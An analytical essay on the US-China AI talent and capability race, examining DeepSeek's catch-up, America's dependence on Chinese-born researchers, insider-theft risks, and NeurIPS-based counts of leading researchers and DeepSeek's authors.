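A follower can skip much of the work that the leader had to do. Zegart said in a Hoover Institution podcast (2025) that DeepSeek "didn't invent" but essentially recreated the performance of OpenAI's best model, knowing that such a model existed. OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. It kept the training method secret, but DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well, only four months later.

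Suppose that the leading laboratory has 50 promising ideas, of which five will work, and has to test all 50 to find them. A follower that learns which five worked can get the same improvement with a tenth of the experiments, so it could keep up with a tenth of the experiment compute. The real reduction is usually smaller, because the follower still has to work out how to make each idea work. DeepSeek, for example, knew that o1 could reason, but had to find its own way to train R1.

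Published research gives a follower more of the details. DeepSeek's V4 uses Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters that Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024 and Moonshot adapted to large models. It also uses a version of hyper-connections, a ByteDance method that widens the path carrying information between layers. DeepSeek found that training with the original version often became unstable in models with many layers, so it limited how the layers could mix signals to keep the signals from growing out of control. Other Chinese laboratories can now use the improved version. If three laboratories each publish a method that makes training 1.3 times as efficient, and the gains combine fully, all three can train 2.2 times as efficiently.

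But American laboratories can read the same papers, and Zegart said in July 2025 that American researchers were already building on DeepSeek's work. Most leading American companies publish less about their own methods, so open publication may help them more than it helps DeepSeek.

A state could speed up research further by pooling its best teams, as China does in *AI 2027*. Separate companies often repeat each other's failed experiments. If five laboratories each test 20 ideas a month, and ten of those ideas are the same at all five, together they test 60 different ideas. A merged laboratory could test 100 with the same chips. However, a merger might take a year or more to organise, and a single leadership could abandon a line of research that one of the separate companies would have pursued successfully. Chinese laboratories also already avoid some duplication by publishing their work,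 so they have less to gain from merging than secretive laboratories would.

People who expect China to catch up quickly can point to the narrowing gap on Arena, a ranking based on which of two models' answers people prefer. Stanford's AI Index for 2026, as reported by Fortune (2026), found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by more than 300 points in May 2023, and by only 39 in March 2026. With a lead of 300 points, people choose the better model about 85% of the time, and with a lead of 39, about 56%. But many of the questions are ordinary ones that several models can answer well, so the ranking may miss differences on harder work.

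DeepSeek's own assessments are less encouraging. In December 2025, *DeepSeek-V3.2* said the gap between open and closed models appeared to be widening because closed models were improving faster. In 2026, *DeepSeek-V4* put the company's best model about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. A company would have little reason to understate its progress in a paper announcing a new model, so these statements are more persuasive than most outside commentary on its talent.

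### Whether a follower can overtake

A follower loses its advantages as it gets closer, because it runs out of proven methods to copy. Copying faster doesn't change this. In the earlier example, where discoveries take four months to reach China, cutting the delay to two months would reduce America's advantage in methods from about 1.4 times to 1.2. Even with no delay, copying alone would only bring China's methods level with America's.

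Matching American researchers would not be enough for China to close the gap, because its laboratories would still have fewer chips. Chinese researchers would have to invent better methods than the American ones and keep them from American laboratories long enough to benefit. DeepSeek, however, has made its reputation by publishing its methods in detail.

DeepSeek's technical reports show more originality than Zegart's description of it as a company that recreated an existing model might suggest. DeepSeek itself developed its compressed attention memory, its way of balancing experts and its sparse attention, and other laboratories have since had reason to copy them. It is less clear whether the same researchers would be first to find a large change of approach, such as training models to reason, where OpenAI's o1 came before DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek's best-documented inventions save compute,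 which is what a laboratory short of chips has most reason to look for. They are good evidence that it can invent under pressure, but weaker evidence that it would choose the right direction without another laboratory to follow.

Zegart suggests instead that overtaking may not matter much. She thinks DeepSeek revealed a race for worldwide AI adoption, which China could win with cheap, freely available models while staying several months behind in capability. If she is right, American companies have a reason to worry about DeepSeek, but that is no reason to expect the capability gap to close.

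## The case that America's lead rests on Chinese-born researchers

Many of the researchers who keep American AI ahead come from China. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Damien Ma, who directs the Endowment's Carnegie China centre, think the United States leads partly because it attracts them. If they are right, its own visa and security policies could shrink that lead, even without a breakthrough in China.

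*Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment study by Ma and Binyi Yang, shows how much migration helps the United States. It covers more than 10,000 researchers with papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Only 13% took their first degree in the United States, compared with 57% in China, but 34% now work in the United States and 41% in China. Migration has therefore greatly narrowed China's lead, which was more than four to one by first degree. The United States had a net gain of 2,145 of these researchers, equal to about 60% of the number who work there.

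Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, found that 87 of the 100 Chinese researchers they followed from 2019 were still at US institutions in 2025. They worry less about these researchers leaving than about fewer new ones coming. If that happened, they fear, the United States would struggle to train or attract enough others.

Ma's favourite examples are researchers like Kaiming He, who studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and took his doctorate in Hong Kong. At Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, he co-wrote the paper on residual networks, a design that made it possible to train much deeper neural networks. It is the most cited research paper of this century. He is now a professor at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind. Ma told this story in a Washington Post article in November, which 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026)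 summarised for Chinese readers. The story supports only part of his case, because although America gained the researcher, the paper was public and laboratories everywhere could use its idea.

### Leading researchers at American institutions

The usual figures for America's dependence on Chinese-born researchers come from MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, which studied NeurIPS authors in 2019 and 2022. It counted researchers as Chinese if their first degree was from China, a rough proxy for being born there. According to *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who’s Powering AI?*, an article from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, 27% of the top researchers at US institutions in 2019 were Chinese and 31% were American. In 2022, 38% were Chinese and 37% were American.

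"Top" here means roughly the best 20% of the field, because NeurIPS accepts about a fifth of the papers it receives. The 2019 sample was small, with 175 randomly chosen papers by 675 authors, including doctoral students. Companies were assigned to the country of their headquarters, so someone at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory could count as working for a US institution.

Carnegie China reports that the Chinese share of top researchers working in the United States rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. Adding this rise to Paulson's 38% may not give the 2025 share, because the two studies seem to use different baselines. Carnegie China puts 46% of the world's top researchers in the United States in 2022, while Paulson put 42% there. About 18% of Carnegie China's 2025 sample had a Chinese first degree and worked outside China. Even if all of them worked in the United States, they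 would make up only about half of the top researchers there.

In March 2026, The Economist applied Paulson's method to 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025, which had almost 4,000 authors. About 35% of those at American institutions had a first degree from China, and about as many had one from the United States. The Chinese share is slightly below Paulson's figure for 2022, so it isn't clear that it has risen since. A share of a third or a little more fits all the recent counts reasonably well.

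The Chinese share of America's top researchers could rise without America attracting more of the world's talent. In Carnegie China's figures, the proportion of top researchers who work in the United States fell from 46% to 34% in three years. Chinese researchers in America therefore became a smaller part of the world's top talent even as their share of the American group grew, unless that share was below about 11% in 2022, which none of the counts suggests.

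### Staff at the leading laboratories

Figures for individual companies vary much more. When Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a new "superintelligence" laboratory in June 2025, he named 11 researchers who were joining it. Citing a memo they had seen, Metz and Tan report in the New York Times article *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* that all 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China. A longer staff list that leaked soon afterward described half of the laboratory's researchers as being from China.

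The Economist examined 483 people whom OpenAI credited for GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. Five of the 12 founders of Elon Musk's xAI were of Chinese descent, according to TMTPost's *Behind the U.S.-China AI Race*.

Each of these figures defines "Chinese" differently. Counts based on Chinese degrees miss people who left China before university, such as Greg Yang, one of xAI's founders, who comes from Hunan province but studied at Harvard. Counts based on birth or descent would include him.

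The definition can't explain all of the difference, though. The Economist's test for GPT-5 was broader than the one in the NeurIPS studies, since a degree of any level was enough, yet it produced a much lower share. One reason is that the 483 contributors included marketing, design and leadership staff. If only half of the contributors did technical work, and the 15% (about 72 people) were all in that half, their share of technical staff would be 30%, close to The Economist's figure for NeurIPS. More than half may have done technical work, in which case the Chinese share of OpenAI's researchers would be lower than the conference counts suggest.

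Meta's figures, by contrast, cover only 11 people, whom Zuckerberg recruited in a few months, largely to do research. In a group that small, a single hire changes the share by nine points. The figures provide little evidence about Meta's other staff, let alone the whole industry.

NeurIPS is also an imperfect guide to the companies that build the best models. Of the 87 researchers who stayed in the United States in Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up, 41 worked for companies and 46 at universities. Leading American companies publish less of their work, while Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion. According to ITIF's account of the Paulson data, 47% of the world's top 20% of researchers in 2022 came from China, but only 26% of the top 2% did. A laboratory that hires mostly from the very top might therefore have a smaller share of Chinese researchers than the conference does.

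The claim about published research is therefore better supported than the claim about the frontier laboratories. The laboratories' Chinese share could plausibly be between a sixth and a half, and it probably varies a lot between companies. Even a sixth would include people who are hard to replace. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of Jing Li, a core member of the teams behind OpenAI's image and video generators, who studied physics at Peking University before her doctorate at MIT.

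### The security objection

Dependence on Chinese researchers can also look like a weakness. An employee of a leading laboratory may know how its best model was trained, or be able to copy the model. Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with the state's intelligence services, and someone with family in China might find it hard to refuse. If an employee handed over the model or the training methods, the United States would lose some of the advantage that its export controls are meant to protect.

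Employees sometimes steal secrets. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages of confidential material about Google's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. The case shows how much a single employee can take, but it is poor evidence that China presses researchers abroad into spying, because Ding was trying to build a business.

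The US government has responded with prosecutions and with restrictions on who can come. A 2020 presidential order bars some Chinese graduate students and researchers, and Ma wants the government to repeal it. More recently, the Trump administration has begun revoking the visas of Chinese students with ties to China's government, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Universities have also acted under political pressure. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after members of Congress asked it to document its researchers' ties to institutions in China.

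These measures have affected many people who had done nothing wrong. Several prominent indictments of Chinese researchers collapsed on further investigation, Sheehan and Zhuang write, and 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese in a 2021 survey felt the government had racially profiled them. Company executives can drive people away as well. The researcher Yao Shunyu said he left Anthropic partly because its leaders had publicly called China a serious security threat. (Tencent's chief AI scientist is a different man with the same name.) He moved to Google, so he remained at an American company.

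### Whether exclusion would make secrets safer

Sheehan answers the security objection by arguing that Chinese researchers contribute more than any spies among them could steal. He told Nikkei Asia that nobody knows how many engage in espionage, but that Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of American AI research and it is hard to imagine theft on that scale.

This argument is convincing for ordinary research secrets, which leak anyway and lose their value within months, but less so for the parameters of a finished model. Someone who copied the parameters would take the results of thousands of people's work and an enormous training run at once, and China could use the model immediately. *AI 2027* describes such a theft. A small chance of one might outweigh years of useful work by the thief, though not the work of all the other Chinese researchers a general ban would exclude.

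A ban also probably wouldn't prevent the theft. A different hiring policy would probably not have stopped the hacker who broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stole details of its technology. China could also recruit or blackmail employees of other nationalities. ITIF argues for better security instead of exclusion. A laboratory can limit how many people have access to its most valuable files and watch for large downloads by anyone. Such rules have drawbacks too, since researchers who can't see each other's work make slower progress, but they don't require a laboratory to guess employees' loyalty from their nationality.

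Exclusion can even transfer knowledge that a spy would have trouble stealing. A researcher who has spent five years at an American laboratory knows which experiments failed, which problems turned out to matter and how the team solved them. If the government makes that person leave, they can take much of this knowledge to a Chinese competitor without copying a file. Contracts and trade-secret law give American companies some protection, but the researcher will still remember what worked.

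The case for keeping Chinese researchers is therefore strongest for those already doing advanced work in America. It is weaker for new students, who have fewer secrets to take home at first but will learn more if they stay.

### How much the United States would lose

Supporters of this view rarely estimate how much American progress would slow if Chinese-born researchers stopped coming. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Metz and Tan that people see this as a real threat to American companies' edge. A rough calculation suggests the threat is real but would develop slowly.

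NeurIPS accepted about four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, while the American share of top researchers fell from 59% to 34%. These figures imply that the number of top researchers in the United States grew by about 15% a year. Suppose this growth continues, with 35% of the newcomers coming from China. If those researchers stopped coming and nobody took their place, the United States would have about 12% fewer top researchers after three years than it would otherwise have had, and about 18% fewer after five.

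The effect on progress depends on how much researchers matter compared with compute. If methods improve in proportion to the number of researchers, they would improve 12% more slowly after three years. In the AI Futures Project's extreme case, where 1,000 times as much talent makes progress only 25 times faster, the slowdown would be about 6%. If, as assumed earlier, each year methods become three times as efficient and effective compute grows tenfold, American laboratories would by then be losing between a third and two-thirds of a month of their lead per year. That loss would matter over a decade, but it would not soon erase a lead of several months.

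American laboratories would surely replace some of the missing Chinese researchers with people from India, Europe or elsewhere, which would reduce the loss. But universities depend on foreign students for much of their laboratory work. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that people who were not US citizens made up nearly half of the country's new PhDs in fields relevant to AI. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, sees little sign that the government is making the large investments needed to replace them. With fewer doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, professors would also find it harder to train Americans.

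IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) notes that recent restrictions may not yet show in the data, because many researchers in the Carnegie China sample chose to study or work in America years ago. A student who decides in 2026 not to start an American doctorate would probably not have joined a laboratory until around 2031. If AI begins to do most AI research before then, as the AI Futures Project expects, that student's absence will hardly affect the laboratories. The restrictions would do more damage to America in its contest with China if progress is slower and human researchers remain essential through the 2030s.

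Driving out the Chinese researchers already in America would do more harm, and much sooner. If the 35% of top researchers with Chinese first degrees all left, the same calculation suggests America would lose one to two months of its lead each year, not counting the disruption to teams that suddenly lost a third of their members. A three-month lead could then disappear within about three years.

### How much China would gain

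When a Chinese researcher does not come to America, America's loss could be larger than China's gain. A researcher whom America turns away might go to Singapore, Canada or Britain. One who stays in China joins a research community that is already large but short of chips for experiments, and so may achieve less there than in an American laboratory. ITIF therefore oversimplifies when it calls the contest for talent largely zero-sum on the grounds that each Chinese researcher who moves to America is one fewer for China.

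By the figures above, Chinese researchers in America make up about 12% of the world's top researchers. If all of them went home, which is the upper limit, China's share would rise from 41% to 53%. Its pool of top researchers would grow by about 29%, but its supply of chips would stay the same.

A few of them could matter far more than these averages suggest. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and then returned to China, where his company now makes the best open-weight models. Any estimate that counts him as one researcher among thousands will understate what China gained from his return.

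The Hoover Institution warns that many Chinese researchers never come to the United States, and American policy has less influence over them. Welcoming Chinese researchers can help America stay ahead, but keeping them can't slow China much because China is increasingly able to replace them.

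## How many leading researchers China has, and where they work

Most figures on where leading AI researchers come from and where they work are based on the Global AI Talent Tracker. MacroPolo produced the first two editions, covering 2019 and 2022, before it closed in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment published the third in September 2026, and it was the first to show more leading researchers working in China (41%) than in the United States (34%). China also leads in other counts, but by less in the more selective ones.

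### How the Tracker counts researchers

The Tracker covers people who had papers at that year's NeurIPS conference. For each author, it records the country of their first degree (which it uses as a proxy for nationality), where they did graduate study and where they work now. It counts doctoral students as working where they study.

*The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (MacroPolo, 2023) reports that NeurIPS accepted 21.6% of submitted papers in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022. The rate was roughly a quarter in 2025. MacroPolo used the earlier rates to describe NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20% of the field, but the rates apply to papers, not people. Someone who submits five papers has five chances to get in, and some excellent researchers never submit any. The Tracker also counts all authors equally, whether they led the work or ran a few experiments for it.

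The first two editions used small random samples. For 2025, the Carnegie Endowment used AI tools to process the career histories of more than 10,000 of the conference's 25,677 authors (10,280, according to 凤凰网). Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the histories came from OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions, where researchers enter their own details, and that people checked the results. A sample this large leaves little room for chance errors. It could still be biased, since it covers authors with full career histories, and researchers in one country may fill in their profiles more carefully than those in another.

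### From 2019 to 2025

In the table below, the paper counts for 2019 and 2022 and the 29% figure for first degrees in 2019 come from MacroPolo's 2023 update. The other 2019 figures come from MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), and the rest come from the Carnegie Endowment.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
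| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | almost 60% | 46% | 34% |
| Chinese-origin researchers who work in China | 34% | 57% | 69% |

The last row is China's retention rate. The 69% includes both researchers who never left and those who went abroad for a doctorate and came back. The American rate was 89% in 2025, about the same as in 2019, when one in ten researchers with an American first degree worked abroad. The rate was 77% for South Korea and 60% for Europe.

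Multiplying China's share of first degrees by its retention rate gives the share of the world's leading researchers who took their first degree in China and work there:

57% × 69% ≈ 39%

That is nearly all of the 41% who work in China. Allowing for rounding, only 2–5% of the leading researchers in China took their first degree outside the country, and some of those are probably Chinese people who went abroad as undergraduates. China has built the world's largest group of leading researchers and recruited almost none of them from other countries.

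The same calculation for the United States gives a very different result:

13% × 89% ≈ 12%

The United States has 34% of the world's leading researchers, and about two-thirds of them took their first degree abroad. MacroPolo found much the same in 2019, when scientists educated in other countries produced two-thirds of the top papers at American institutions. America's dependence on foreign-educated researchers has hardly changed since then, although its share of the world's leading researchers has fallen.

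The share of leading researchers who earned their first degree in China and work there has risen from 26% in 2022 to 39%. Two changes contributed about equally. The share of leading researchers with a first degree from China rose from 46% to 57%, and the share of that group working in China rose from 57% to 69%. Either change alone would have raised the 26% to about 32%.

China's larger number of science graduates, the first of these causes, will be hard for any American policy to affect. China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020 and the United States about 500,000, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), a ratio of 3.4 to one. Among NeurIPS authors, the ratio of Chinese to American first degrees is 4.4 to one. So Chinese science graduates are, if anything, more likely than American ones to publish at the conference, perhaps because a larger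 share of them choose AI or because Chinese universities reward such papers more.

The United States has more leading researchers than before, even though its share has fallen. If the number of authors has grown in line with accepted papers since 2022, the number working in the United States has risen by about 60% and the number in China has more than tripled. Some of this growth must come from the conference getting bigger, not from a doubling of excellent researchers worldwide. Authors in 2025 are therefore a less exclusive group than those in 2019, and China gained most of its share during that expansion.

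### Why accounts of 2022 disagree

Older accounts of the 2022 edition put 42% of leading researchers in the United States and 28% in China. The Carnegie Endowment now gives 46% and 27% for the same year, which The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports as 46.4% and 27.1%.

A likely reason for the difference is that there are two ways to define where someone works, and MacroPolo used both in its 2019 edition. It used the employer's headquarters when it described the staff of American institutions, and the researcher's own location when it described the careers of Chinese researchers. Going by headquarters counts staff at American companies' laboratories in China as working in America, so it should raise the American share and lower the Chinese one, which matches the direction of the difference. But China's share differs by only one percentage point and America's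 by four, so most of the extra American researchers would have to be in places like Google DeepMind's London office, which is plausible but still a guess.

Incomplete records are a less likely reason. If the Carnegie Endowment had simply dropped researchers whose workplace was unknown, both countries' shares should have risen in proportion. As America's share rose from 42% to 46%, China's would have risen from 28% to about 31%, but it fell.

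China gained 13 or 14 points by 2025, depending on the baseline. The size of the American decline is less certain, at 12 points by the new figures and eight by the old ones.

### What the 30-to-1 ratio means

The 2025 edition also reports that for every researcher with an American first degree who works in China, 30 with a Chinese first degree work in the United States, down from 46 in 2022.

For every 30 Chinese researchers in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had "made the opposite journey", according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment calls this a balance of "talent flows", but the ratio compares where people were in 2025, not how many moved that year, so the 30 would include a professor who left Beijing for Stanford in 2005.

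The reported net gains and losses are also totals built up over whole careers. The United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers and China a net loss of 1,729. Subtracting the number who earned their first degree in each country from the number who worked there gives nearly the same figures, and rounding explains the differences. In a sample of 10,280, about 3,520 people worked in the United States and about 1,340 had an American first degree, a difference of 2,180. About 4,170 worked in China and about 5,860 had a Chinese first degree, a difference of 1,690.

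China can therefore have a net "loss" of 1,729 researchers even in a year when more people move there than leave. In 2022, the number of leading researchers working in China was 41% lower than the number with a Chinese first degree. By 2025, the gap had narrowed to 29%. Measuring how many people move each year requires following individuals over time, as Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) did for AI workers between April 2024 and September 2025.

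The 30-to-1 ratio also exaggerates how much more willing Chinese researchers are to move, because there are many more of them. About 35% of leading researchers at American institutions have a Chinese first degree, which would be around 1,230 people in the Carnegie Endowment's sample. At 30 to 1, the number of people with American first degrees working in China would be about 40. Those groups are about 21% of Chinese-origin researchers and 3% of American-origin researchers, a ratio of seven to one.

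The fall from 46 to 30 is weak evidence of a change in direction. So few American-origin researchers work in China that a handful of people can change the ratio a lot, especially in the smaller 2022 sample. The ratio also fell partly because Chinese-origin researchers in America make up a smaller share of the world's total than they did in 2022.

### Counts by The Economist and Digital Science

The Economist counted NeurIPS authors for 2025 and found that 51% had begun their careers in China and 12% in the United States. About 37% worked for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. China had kept 68% of its graduates.

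The two counts agree on almost everything except the share of researchers with Chinese first degrees, which is six percentage points lower in The Economist's. Its sample had almost 4,000 authors, but they came from only 600 papers, and co-authors often come from the same country. Even if each paper's co-authors all came from the same country, the sample would be as informative as 600 independent people, with a margin of error of about four points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The Carnegie Endowment's reliance on full career histories might explain it, if Chinese researchers are more likely to provide them.

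The Economist also looked at lead authors, which avoids giving minor contributors equal weight. In 2025, for the first time, more papers had lead authors in China than in either America or Europe. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) examined every accepted paper and found that the research was concentrating in Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco.

The Economist wrote that if the trend of the past decade continues, leading researchers in China could outnumber those in America by two to one in 2028. A further rise in retention alone wouldn't be enough. If China's retention rate rose by another 12 points, to 81%, but its share of first degrees stayed at 57%, China would have about 46% of the world's leading researchers. The American share would have to fall from 34% to 23% for the ratio to reach two to one. This is possible if every trend continues, but China's share of first degrees can't keep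 rising by 11 points every three years for long.

The research-data company Digital Science counts a much broader group, everyone actively publishing on AI, using its publications database, Dimensions. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) introduced the company's study, by its chief executive, Daniel Hook. The study found 30,000 active AI researchers in China, according to Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025). A more recent count, reported by 凤凰网, found 51,000 in China and 14,000 in the United States.

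The two totals probably use different definitions of an active researcher, since China is unlikely to have gained 21,000 AI researchers in a little over a year. The ratio between countries is more useful than either total. In the newer count, China has 3.6 times as many researchers as the United States, but slightly fewer per million people (about 36, compared with about 41).

Students make up 47% of China's AI researchers, compared with about 30% in the West, according to Digital Science data reported by The Economist. If those shares also apply to the newer count, China has about 27,000 researchers who are not students and the United States about 10,000, which reduces China's lead to 2.8 to one. The students may matter more later, since many will be experienced researchers by the early 2030s.

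Jensen Huang's claim that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese fits the NeurIPS data on first degrees well. He later claimed that half of them are in China, but the share among leading researchers is lower, at about 40%.

### Whether the best researchers are in China

China has 3.6 times as many active AI researchers as the United States and about 1.2 times as many NeurIPS authors. But in MacroPolo's latest count, for 2022, far more of the top 2% of researchers worked in the United States than in any other country.

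China has also been catching up among the most elite researchers. According to MacroPolo (2019), researchers born in China did only about 9% of the most elite work at NeurIPS 2018. By 2022, 26% of the top 2% of researchers had earned their first degree in China, a little over half of China's share of the top 20%. If that ratio still held in 2025, when 57% of the top 20% came from China, about 32% of the top 2% would be of Chinese origin. The true figure could well be higher, because the top researchers in a field have usually worked in it for some time, and China's researchers are young. Many researchers of Chinese origin work in the United States, so China's share of the top 2% by workplace would be lower.

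China does better on citations, receiving over 40% of the world's total in AI research, according to Digital Watch's *Report shows China outpacing the US and EU in AI research*. But China also publishes more AI research than the United States, Britain and the European Union combined, so its share of citations would be large even if its papers were ordinary. Citations per paper would be a better measure of quality, although researchers also tend to cite people they know, which favours large national communities.

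AI research is also a broad category in such databases. It includes papers that apply existing methods to medical images or crop yields, and these can be useful and widely cited without helping anyone build a better language model.

Prizes and famous papers are too few to show how common top research is in China. Nikkei Asia reported that a member of Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the top papers at a recent conference, which is good evidence that a Chinese company that builds leading models also does some of the field's best research. 凤凰网's headline claim that the strongest papers all come from China rests mainly on one paper, on residual networks, which Kaiming He and his colleagues wrote at an American company's laboratory.

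The evidence on quality is therefore thinner than the evidence on numbers. China has many excellent researchers, and its share of the best ones has grown quickly. It is unclear whether China now has more of the very best than the United States. The last good count, from 2022, suggested that it did not.

### Conference authors and the people who build models

Even a perfect count of NeurIPS authors would leave out many of the people who determine how good a country's models are. Training a large model takes engineers who keep thousands of chips working together, people who collect and clean data, and programmers who make the calculations run faster. They may never write a conference paper. Researchers at the leading American companies often can't publish their best ideas because their employers keep those ideas secret.

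The Economist thought this secrecy might tilt its own count towards China, where academics and companies have more reason to publish. In the Tracker's ranking of institutions, Google employed the most authors in 2022, but by 2025 Peking University was first and Tsinghua second. Google may have lost ground partly because it published less, in which case some researchers who still work in the field are no longer counted. Meanwhile, many of the authors at the two universities are professors and students who have never had enough chips to train a large model.

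A fairly small number of unpublished researchers could change this result. If the Carnegie Endowment's percentages hold for all 25,677 authors, about 1,640 more of them work in China than in the United States. The two countries would be level if American companies had 1,640 more unpublished researchers of the same standard than Chinese companies did. OpenAI alone credited 483 people for GPT-5. Some of them were not researchers, and some surely do publish, but a few companies of that size could account for much of the difference. America may therefore still have as many leading researchers as China, or slightly more. It is much less likely that unpublished researchers hide an American lead as large as the one in 2019, when the United States had more than five times China's share.

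The number of leading researchers may also matter less than the contest over it suggests. The same percentages imply that about 10,400 NeurIPS authors work in China. DeepSeek's seven main papers have 356 authors in total, according to the Hoover Institution, equal to about 3% of that number. China therefore has enough researchers to staff dozens of teams as large as DeepSeek's, and so does the United States. Another few thousand conference authors would do little for China's best models unless they joined laboratories with enough chips to test their ideas. It would be more useful to know what kind of people those 356 are, and whether China can produce many more like them.

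## Who built DeepSeek's models

More than half of the DeepSeek authors with known careers have worked or studied only in China. This is the main finding of Zegart and Johnston's two studies of the company, and it is good evidence that China can build strong models with people it trained itself. The finding is fairly solid for the company as a whole but much less certain for the small core team that has worked on every major model.

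### How the studies traced careers

For their first study, in April 2025, Zegart and Johnston took the names on DeepSeek's first five research papers and looked them up in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications. Authors usually give their university or employer on a paper, so listing a person's papers by date gives a rough career history. Their update, published by the Hoover Institution in June 2026, adds the papers on V3.2 and V4.

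| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Some US affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

The V3 paper lists 197 authors. About a quarter of them did no research; 30 labelled data and 17 worked in business or compliance.

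The 2026 percentages also leave out 85 authors whose careers are unknown. With them included, the all-China share would be between 41% (145 of 356), if none of them had spent their whole career in China, and 65% (230 of 356), if all of them had. The true share is probably in the upper part of that range. In the first study, the ten authors who had a profile but no recorded institution averaged only about four publications each, so most were probably junior and had had less time to go abroad.

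The all-China category is also strict. It excludes someone who took every degree in Beijing but spent a year in Singapore, and the first study seems to count even Hong Kong separately from mainland China. But OpenAlex can miss an American master's degree if the student published nothing while there.

Of the 49 authors with US affiliations in the first study, 31 had spent just one year in the United States. The other 18, or 9% of the 201 authors with known careers, had spent two years or more there. American universities therefore trained less of the team than the 24% shown in the table.

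### Authors confused with their namesakes

OpenAlex sorts papers by author automatically, which is difficult with Chinese names because different names often look the same in the Latin alphabet. *DeepSeek-V4* lists the name Yao Li twice among its authors. If OpenAlex merges two people, it can wrongly attribute a stranger's American career to a DeepSeek engineer.

This seems to have happened to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, whom the first study describes as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States. According to Fortune (2025), he grew up in Zhanjiang, in southern China, and earned his degrees at Zhejiang University. 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) reports that his fund was the only one of China's top quantitative funds without a founder who had worked for an American or European hedge fund.

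Other entries look doubtful too. The American institutions linked to DeepSeek's authors include Boston Children's Hospital, the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, and a fuel cell maker. The study names Ruiqi Ge, Peiyi Wang and Bingxuan Wang as examples of researchers who went to the United States and stayed. But a year later V4's author list still included Ge and Peiyi Wang as current members of DeepSeek's team, and Bingxuan Wang had moved to Tencent.

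Some researchers who have worked only in China look as if they have international careers because they are wrongly credited with a foreign job held by someone with the same name. These errors make DeepSeek's team seem less home-grown than it is. The size of the effect is unknown, but it could be large in a small group.

### The core team

Zegart and Johnston use the name "Key Team" for the 31 people who appear on all the papers. In the 2026 update, only ten of them had spent their whole recorded careers in China. Taken at face value, this means about a third of the Key Team trained entirely in China, compared with more than half of all authors. That would weaken the claim that China no longer needs foreign training for its best people.

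The first study gave a different result for nearly the same people. It had affiliations for 28 of the 31 and found that 14 had been abroad and the other 14 had spent their careers entirely in China. Anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five, so the group cannot have gained members. It should have lost Fuli Luo, who was on the first five but is not listed on either *DeepSeek-V3.2* or V4. The best-known people to leave the core team went to other Chinese companies. The fall from 14 to ten therefore probably comes from changes in the records, and the share of the core team trained only in China could easily be half.

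### What the citations show

The 80 authors with some US affiliation average 4,108 citations each, the most of any group at DeepSeek. People who worked at American universities may plausibly have been stronger researchers, or learned more there. But the same pattern would also appear if OpenAlex confused namesakes, because an engineer merged with an established American professor gains both a US affiliation and the professor's citations.

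The averages also depend heavily on a few people. In the first study, the 49 authors with US affiliations averaged 2,168 citations, but their median was 565. The nine who had spent five years or more in the United States accounted for nearly two-fifths of the group's citations. The group's median was still higher than the median for all DeepSeek authors, which was 249.

The rise in the median citation count for all authors, from 249 to 681, is poor evidence that the team became more accomplished. Every author of a paper gets credit for all its citations, so a graduate who helped with R1 could gain hundreds from that paper alone. The Hoover Institution acknowledges that DeepSeek's fame explains part of the rise.

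Zegart and Johnston also used citations to dispute the popular view that DeepSeek's researchers were inexperienced, arguing that many of its core contributors were more established than the people behind OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek's researchers were not novices, but this comparison is uneven because it sets DeepSeek's core team, with a median of 501 citations, against everyone on OpenAI's list, with a median of 338. When both lists include everyone, OpenAI's median is higher and its average is four times as high.

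### Why 70% is not a return rate

Among the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Everyone in the sample had written papers for a company in China, so this figure doesn't measure how many of all Chinese researchers who go abroad come home.

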